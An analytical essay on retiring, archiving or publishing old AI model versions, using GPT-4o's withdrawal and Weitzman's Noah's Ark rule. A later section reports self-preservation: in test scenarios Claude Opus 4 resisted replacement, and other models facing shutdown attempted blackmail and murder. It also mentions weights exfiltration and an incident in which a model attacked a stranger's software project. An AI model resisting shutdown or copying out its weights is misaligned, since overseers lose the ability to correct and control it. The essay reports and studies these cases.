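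A 0.1% share of 100 million users is 100,000 people. The figure may also understate demand among people who had the option. If it counts all users, and only the one in 20 who paid could choose the model, 0.1% of the total is 2% of those with a choice. That is still a small minority, but a developer deciding whether to withdraw a model should know whether the percentage is of all users or only of those who could choose it.

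OpenAI gave no safety reason when it announced the removal, but it had raised one before. Wu (2026) records in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that OpenAI listed less "unhealthy" emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements over GPT-4o. A member of OpenAI's technical staff publicly called the older model insufficiently aligned, meaning that its behaviour didn't match what its developer intended. VentureBeat reports a related argument that the campaign to save GPT-4o was evidence of the problem, because the model pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. This can't be the whole explanation, since people also campaign to keep things that are good for them, and some protesters had lost a working tool.

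In November 2025, two legal groups filed seven lawsuits against OpenAI on behalf of six adults and a teenager, four of whom had died by suicide. The plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released GPT-4o too early, despite internal warnings that it was sycophantic and psychologically manipulative (Ortutay, 2025, *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*, Associated Press). OpenAI called the cases heartbreaking and said it was reviewing them.

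Eight state attorneys general also filed complaints against OpenAI on 14 October 2026, after Florida had sued in June (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The states accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims of safety, and cite the sycophancy of some of its models as evidence that it tried to make users dependent. These suits concern ChatGPT in general, so they aren't all evidence against GPT-4o, and allegations don't establish what caused a death. But the suits show that a developer can face claims over a model long after replacing it.

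*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) compares three OpenAI models more directly. The researchers ran 14 scripted conversations, on subjects such as grief, panic attacks and self-harm, five times with each model. An AI judge then scored the 2,100 replies out of ten, using criteria from clinical psychology.

| | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
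| Recognising a crisis | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Avoiding harmful advice | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be due to chance, but the differences in crisis recognition and safe advice were not. In a conversation with a child who was self-harming, GPT-4o scored 3.6 for recognising the crisis in the early messages, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. In the conversation about panic attacks, GPT-5-mini scored 7.64 for safe advice, compared with 9.68 for GPT-4o. So the older model was more dangerous for some vulnerable people and safer for others. The study used short scripts and compared GPT-4o with small models, so it can't show how months of conversation affected anyone, or whether users were wrong to find GPT-5 colder.

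Users who want GPT-4o kept argue partly that its replacement lacks what they valued. Wu collected 61,846 posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and concluded that a newer version isn't necessarily an effective substitute for users of the old one. Wu also points out that the version of GPT-4o people used in ChatGPT during the model's last year was available to programmers only under a name that always pointed to the latest version, and that OpenAI removed that name on 17 February 2026. The newest dated version is from November 2024, so programmers who kept using "GPT-4o" after February had an earlier model than the one many protesters missed.

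Before OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, it had also made ChatGPT switch models during emotional conversations, so a user who had selected GPT-4o could get an answer from a different model. This protected people without altering GPT-4o's weights, but it took the model away in the conversations where some users most wanted it.

The campaign to save GPT-4o was still going in October 2026. QbitAI's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a new proposal for OpenAI to publish the model's weights but not its training data or methods. OpenAI would then no longer pay to run the model, but it also couldn't filter it, reroute risky conversations or withdraw it. Publishing the weights would probably add little to what criminals can already do, because GPT-4o is more than two years old and the UK AI Security Institute estimated in 2025 that the best open models were only four to eight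 months behind closed ones. People who become dependent on the model would still be at risk.

### More versions, more ways to fail

Each additional version a developer keeps running adds a place where an attack or fault can cause harm, but it also makes it more likely that something still works when the newest model fails. Suppose a new version has a 5% chance of a serious failure each year and an older one has 10%. The table applies the earlier formula for two models that fail together.

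| Versions running | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| New version only | 5% | 5% |
| Both, with independent failures | 14.5% | 0.5% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.3 | 12.5% | 2.5% |
| Both, with a correlation of 0.5 | 11.2% | 3.8% |
| Both, where the old one shares all the new one's failures | 10% | 5% |

With two versions, the chances in each row add up to 15%, the sum of each version's risk. Correlation therefore reduces the added danger of a second version and its value as a hedge by the same amount. In the last row, the old version doubles the chance of a failure somewhere and gives no protection. Hidden instructions come close to this case. If the new version's attacks worked on the old one 82.5% of the time, as GPT-5's did on other models, there would be a 4.1% chance that both failed and a 10.9% chance that at least one did.

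A hospital that needs at least one working model worries most about all of them failing, but a failure in just one old model can leak people's records. The danger added by another weak version also depends on what the attacker wants. A criminal who wants help writing malicious software can use any company's model, so one more weak version matters little if easier targets already exist. But a criminal who wants a particular firm's data has to attack the systems that firm runs, and an old model with access to the data may be the easiest way in.

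## Which versions to keep, and in what form

Every old version a developer keeps running costs money and gives attackers another target, so a developer that wants to keep some has to choose which. Conservationists face the same choice among endangered species, since they can't afford to protect them all. In *The Noah's Ark Problem*, the economist Martin Weitzman (1998) derived a rule that ranks species by how much protecting each one achieves per dollar.

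### Weitzman's rule

In Weitzman's story, Noah's ark is too small for every species, and a place on board raises a species' chance of survival without guaranteeing it. Noah gives each species a score:

R = (D + U) × ΔP / C

D is how distinctive the species is, and U is its direct value to people, such as a goat's usefulness or a panda's charm. ΔP is how much a place on the ark raises the species' chance of survival, and C is what the place costs. Noah boards species in order of score, highest first, until the ark is full.

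Weitzman compares a species to a library whose books are its genes, some of which other libraries also hold. Marginal Revolution's *Marty Weitzman’s Noah’s Ark Problem* (2019) imagines one species with a 99% chance of survival and another with 1%, where Noah can use the same resources to add one percentage point to either. Suppose each library has 50 books of its own and 50 that both hold. Helping the endangered library saves 0.01 × (50 + 50 × 0.01), or about 0.5 books on average, because the shared books will almost certainly survive in the other library. Helping the safer library saves 0.01 × (50 + 50 × 0.99), or about one book on average, so Noah should help that one.

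Weitzman found that the best policy is always "extreme", giving full protection to a favoured group of species and the minimum to the rest. Courtois, Figuieres and Mulier (2014), in *Conservation Priorities when Species Interact*, proved that this still holds when species affect each other's survival. But they warn that it may fail if each extra point of safety costs more than the last, as it does for threatened Australian birds.

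Weitzman's argument for concentrating resources fails for stored weights. If each copy of a model has an independent 1% chance of being lost in a year, one copy leaves a 1% risk of losing the model, two leave 0.01% and three leave 0.0001%. A developer with room for six copies and three equally valuable models should therefore store each model twice rather than one of them six times. Running a model is closer to Weitzman's case, because a half-loaded model can't answer anything.

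D is easy to confuse with U. Weitzman complains in *What to preserve* that people who call for saving the whooping crane in the name of diversity often mean that the crane is beautiful or majestic. Users' affection for an old model also belongs under U. When OpenAI announced in November 2026 that it would retire GPT-5.6 from ChatGPT, fans called the decision painful and the replacement inferior (Blake 2026, *OpenAI sets retirement date for GPT-5.6*). If GPT-5.6 does some tasks better than its replacement, that would count towards D as well, but somebody would have to test whether it does.

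### Scoring three versions

A developer could measure the four terms like this:

| Term | Meaning for a model version | How to estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| D | Yearly loss that this version could prevent and the versions already kept could not | Training records show which faults it predates; tests show how often it is right when all the others are wrong |
| U | Yearly value to users and researchers when nothing is wrong | Fees and research requests |
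| ΔP | Rise in the chance that the version is running in time when someone needs it | Practice drills |
| C | Added yearly cost | Hardware, upkeep and the expected harm from attacks or misuse |

With D, U and C all in dollars per year, a score above 1 means that the version is worth more than it costs.

Suppose a developer has archived three old versions, and restoring any of them would take too long in an emergency. It is considering restricted access, which would let approved users run a version now and keep that version ready to take over if the current model fails. The candidates are the current model's immediate predecessor, a near-duplicate of that predecessor with slightly different final training, and an older model from a different base.

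| Candidate | D ($ million) | U ($ million) | ΔP | C ($ million) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predecessor | 4.0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.0 |
| Near-duplicate | 4.0 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 7.4 |
| Distinct older model | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 2.0 |

A developer with $1.3 million a year that simply worked down this list would buy the predecessor and the near-duplicate, which cover the same faults. It should choose the predecessor first and then recalculate D for the others. Because the predecessor is now ready 90% of the time, the near-duplicate's D falls from $4 million to $0.4 million. Suppose $1 million of the older model's $1.5 million comes from faults that the predecessor shares with the current model. The predecessor can't cover those faults, so that $1 million stays, while the other $0.5 million falls to $0.05 million, leaving the older model with a D of $1.05 million.

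| Candidate, with the predecessor already kept | D ($ million) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Distinct older model | 1.05 | 1.55 |
| Near-duplicate | 0.40 | 0.90 |

The older model is now the better choice, and the near-duplicate isn't worth its cost. Even 0.90 is generous, because a software problem that stopped the predecessor would probably stop its near-duplicate too. The developer could also make the opposite mistake and drop both the predecessor and the near-duplicate, because each could look dispensable if it were scored as though the other were sure to be kept.

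The older model's score depends heavily on the $1 million figure, a guess about faults that nobody has found yet. If the true figure is below $450,000, that model isn't worth keeping in this form either. Tests of everyday mistakes can inform the guess but can't settle it, since a sudden serious fault may not resemble those mistakes.

Weitzman's formula also has no term for how species depend on each other, so Courtois and colleagues consider it better suited to a gene bank or zoo than to animals in the wild. If a predator and its prey are about equally valuable, Courtois and colleagues would protect the prey, because the predator needs it. Model versions can depend on each other through shared software. Maintaining the software for one old version may keep three others runnable, so the developer should credit that version with part of the others' value.

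OpenAI's public explanations for retiring models mostly concern U and C. To free computing capacity, it usually withdraws models that are two generations behind, according to IT之家's *OpenAI宣布GPT-6.2 Sol登陆ChatGPT，GPT-5.6系列将于12月23日退役* (2026). When OpenAI announced in May 2026 that it would remove o3 and GPT-4.5 from ChatGPT, it cited their limited use. Both criteria are sensible for freeing chips, but they would remove a little-used model from a different lineage before a popular near-duplicate.

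### What each form can do

The same version can score well in one form and badly in another. Storing three copies of the near-duplicate might cost a few hundred dollars a year, so almost any use would justify them. A developer therefore needs a formula mainly to decide which versions to run, rather than which to archive.

| Form | Useful for | Weakness | Can the developer undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
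| Archive | Repeating old tests, replacing a model in a long outage | Too slow for live checks or sudden failures | Yes |
| Research access | Comparing versions, investigating incidents | Too little capacity for ordinary customers | Yes |
| Standby | Taking over quickly | Earns nothing while it waits | Yes |
| Public service | Checking live answers, serving people who prefer the version | Highest cost, and open to attackers | Yes, though users may come to depend on it |
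| Release of the weights | Research without the developer's permission, survival if the developer fails | No recall, and no filters that users can't remove | No |

Deleting every copy of a model's weights, like publishing them, can't be undone. A developer that archives the weights can still do either later. When nobody knows which old versions will matter, keeping both options is worth much more than the few hundred dollars a year that an archive costs.

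Some people responded to Anthropic's promise to preserve model weights by asking it to publish them instead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, calls this request unreasonable in *Anthropic commits to model weight preservation* because the weights could reveal trade secrets. Even Janus, who opposes retiring models, accepts that companies may protect such secrets.

OpenAI can consistently retire GPT-4o and keep its weights private, because a model may have too few users to justify its chips and still reveal design choices that OpenAI uses in its current products. The campaigner behind the October 2026 proposal to publish the weights objects that OpenAI treats the model as obsolete enough to retire yet valuable enough to lock away forever, according to the Chinese news site QbitAI (量子位).

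A developer could instead give a copy to a trusted custodian. Mowshowitz suggests this in case Anthropic closes before the weights are safe to publish, which would fill the main gap in the company's promise. However, thieves would have another target, and the developer could never be certain that a custodian had returned or destroyed every copy.

### Lessons from seed banks

An archive resembles a seed bank, which stores seeds in cold, dry conditions so that a crop variety can survive even if no farmer grows it. The Svalbard Global Seed Vault in Norway holds duplicates from seed banks around the world. ICARDA, an agricultural research centre, lost access to its seed bank near Aleppo during the Syrian civil war. In 2015 it withdrew some of its duplicates from Svalbard, grew them in Lebanon and Morocco, and later sent fresh seed back to the vault.

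The distant copy preserved the seeds, but turning it back into a working collection took fields, skilled staff and several growing seasons. Stored seeds also slowly die, and a bank that stopped testing them could lose its whole collection without noticing. Seed banks therefore sprout a sample from time to time, and when too few germinate, they grow new plants to replace the stock.

An archived model needs similar checks. Suppose it has a 10% chance of becoming unusable each year. If nobody checks it, the chance that it still works after five years is 0.9⁵, or 59%. If engineers restore it once a year and repair any faults, that chance never falls below 90%. In Weitzman's terms, a yearly check gives a large ΔP (the increase in the chance of survival) for a few hours of chip time and some engineers' work.

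Storage also stops a crop from adapting. A variety kept in a freezer for thirty years has not been exposed to the diseases that have evolved since, much as an archived model has not been trained against recent attacks. Plant breeders often use old varieties as a source of particular genes instead of planting them widely. Similarly, an archived model may be more useful to researchers than to customers.

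### Proving that the weights still exist

Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer has kept its promise to store a model. A cryptographic method called a proof of retrievability could help. The developer first adds redundancy to the file, so that it can repair small losses, and publishes a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents. It then regularly answers random challenges about parts of the file with short proofs that anyone can check against the fingerprint. The proofs don't reveal the weights, and the developer doesn't have to give anyone a copy.

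Random checks work well even on huge files. If 1% of the blocks in a file are missing, a check of 460 random blocks will find at least one of them about 99% of the time, since 0.99⁴⁶⁰ is about 0.01.

The cryptographic proof shows only that the developer still has the file it registered, which might not contain the released model. An auditor would first have to load the file, run it, and confirm that it behaves like that model. Repeating this check every few years would test whether the software needed to run the model still works, which the proof can't do. This kind of proof also can't show that a developer has deleted a model, because the developer could have another copy.

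### How much is enough?

Archiving has broad support, even among people who disagree about the reasons. The programmer Simon Willison, whom Mowshowitz quotes, considers it bizarre to worry about a model's preferences but is entirely in favour of archiving weights. The main disagreement is over access.

Anthropic stores every public model and has kept one, Claude Opus 3, available after retirement. It hopes to eventually make other past models public again, and in 2025 it was exploring how to keep selected ones available as costs fell. Mowshowitz wants continued access to all the major releases and would accept high prices and slow service, but he admits he doesn't know the cost even to an order of magnitude. A large developer could easily afford to run the models in daily batches or monthly sessions, if he would settle for that.

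*Model Weight Preservation is not enough* asks developers to save conversations as well, with a note of which model took part in each. The essay's concern is the possible welfare of individual conversations, but the records would also let engineers compare models by replaying real requests on a restored one. The essay quotes a proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom to spend perhaps 0.1% of an AI's running budget on such storage, which would be $420 a year for two permanently loaded copies costing $420,000 a year. Privacy is a bigger obstacle than money. The essay acknowledges that users delete their conversations and that business customers have private installations. A permanent record of what millions of people told a chatbot would also be very attractive to thieves.

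Tessera and Janus oppose all current retirements. They argue that retirement is at least partly irreversible and that developers shouldn't do it while so much about models remains uncertain. Storing the weights doesn't fully address their objection, because users move their work to other tools while a model is unavailable, and bringing it back doesn't restore what they had built around it. The same problem affects fallbacks, since customers' software gradually becomes incompatible with an old version. But this is a reason to keep recent versions available for longer, and only a weak reason to keep one that customers left years ago. Tessera and Janus would consider it an improvement if developers retired models only when demand fell too low, or passed them to a non-profit custodian.

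OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and older models* argues for concentrating on the most-used models. That argument is sound if an old version benefits only its users, but a hedge is meant to protect everyone else too. It is therefore a reason not to keep an old model for its remaining fans, but it doesn't settle whether the company should keep one as a fallback or baseline.

### Models that resist replacement

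Anthropic has a safety reason for preserving models, which is that they may behave badly when they face replacement. This reason applies even if newer models have no faults. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 learned that its developer might take it offline and replace it. It argued for its continued existence, especially when the replacement didn't share its values. It strongly preferred ethical means, but when the scenario left it no other option, it did things that Anthropic considered seriously misaligned. Haggstrom notes that in related simulations, leading models facing shutdown attempted blackmail and even murder.

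Anthropic wants to train models to react better to being replaced. It also thinks developers can reduce the danger by making retirement less alarming to the models, for example by promising to keep their weights and interviewing them about their preferences. It lists possible harm to the models themselves as another reason for these measures, and calls it the most speculative. In a pilot interview, Claude Sonnet 3.6 was generally neutral about its retirement. It asked for a standard interview process and more support for users who would miss it, and Anthropic acted on both requests.

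Preserving a model's weights might not remove its motive to resist replacement. A model that wants to keep existing might accept being archived. But if a model objects to its successor's values, archiving it wouldn't stop the successor from taking over its work, which is the situation Claude Opus 4 resisted most. Researchers could run the same scenario with and without a credible statement that the weights will survive, and compare how often the model misbehaves. Anthropic's 2025 announcement reports no such comparison.

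The problem may also be shrinking. Starlight (2026) writes in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer Claude models are much less averse to retirement than older ones, based on data from Anima Labs, which Tessera and Janus founded. Starlight suspects that the newer models have adapted to an unhealthy relationship with their developer. Anthropic's training may instead have made them less averse, or they may have learned what to say in interviews. It is hard to tell which explanation is right from the interviews, since a model's answers depend on who is asking and how.

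Haggstrom rejects the whole approach. He argues that if a developer has to adopt a policy because the opposite might provoke its AI into dangerous behaviour, it should never have built and deployed that AI. He is right that a promise to a model is a poor safety measure to depend on. A developer that fears what a model will do when threatened with replacement needs to limit what the model can do. But his objection doesn't apply to storing weights for other reasons, and he agrees that the research case is fairly uncontroversial.

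His other objection applies to storage itself. He imagines people discovering, after a model has been in use for some time, that it can help build biological weapons or improve itself. Someone could steal the stored weights, or the model or a related AI could copy them out. Haggstrom concludes that Anthropic should break its promise in that case, and that it shouldn't have made the promise unconditional.

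The most dangerous model may also be the one that investigators most need. When Mythos 5 attacked a stranger's software project, researchers learned a great deal by replaying the incident with the same model. A reader of Haggstrom's essay suggests keeping such a model offline in a maximum-security facility for a limited period and then deleting it. That seems a better default than permanent storage or immediate destruction, but the developer would need to settle the conditions in advance, because during an emergency the developer would be tempted to delete the evidence of its own mistakes.

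### Who should pay?

Weitzman's *Economic Profitability versus Ecological Entropy* models how each additional field of a widely grown crop makes it more likely that a new disease will evolve to attack that crop everywhere. A farmer who plants the most profitable variety gets the higher yield, but growers around the world share the added risk. Similarly, a hospital that adopts the most popular AI model gets good performance but makes an attack on that model slightly more rewarding.

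Developers have too little reason to pay for diversity if others receive most of the benefit. Suppose a developer spends $800,000 a year on an old version and gets back $500,000 in fees and avoided losses, while customers and researchers gain another $1 million. The developer will drop the version, although it is worth $1.5 million a year in total. A payment of just over $300,000 a year would give the developer a reason to keep it.

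Beneficiaries can pay when they are easy to identify. A bank that needs last year's model as a fallback can reserve capacity for it, as some OpenAI customers may be able to do. It is harder to charge for safety research, since everyone can use the findings once researchers publish them, so a public fund or a levy on developers would be a better way to pay for versions kept for that purpose. The money should go only to versions that developers would otherwise drop. Weitzman's formula includes ΔP for this reason, since there is no gain from paying for a version that would survive anyway.

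But old versions may not need to supply much of this diversity, because several developers already sell current models. If one company fails or a government blocks its model, a rival's product is a better substitute than the company's own old version. Rivals' models make everyday mistakes about as independently of each other as versions within one family do, or slightly more so, and they are usually more accurate than old versions.

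If the whole industry adopted the same fault, such as a flawed training method, only older models would lack it. Even then, society would need just a few good older models from any developer, rather than one from each. Older models with downloadable weights, such as Llama 3.3, already provide some protection against this, and universities can store them without asking for permission. A small public archive that kept a dozen of them working would cost far less than paying every company to keep its old models running.

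A company needs its own earlier versions to learn whether its training has made a model more deceptive. This kind of comparison is the only use of old models that another developer's models can't serve. The company gets much of the benefit, and running the old versions only for occasional tests costs little, so regulators could reasonably expect large developers to pay for these tests themselves.
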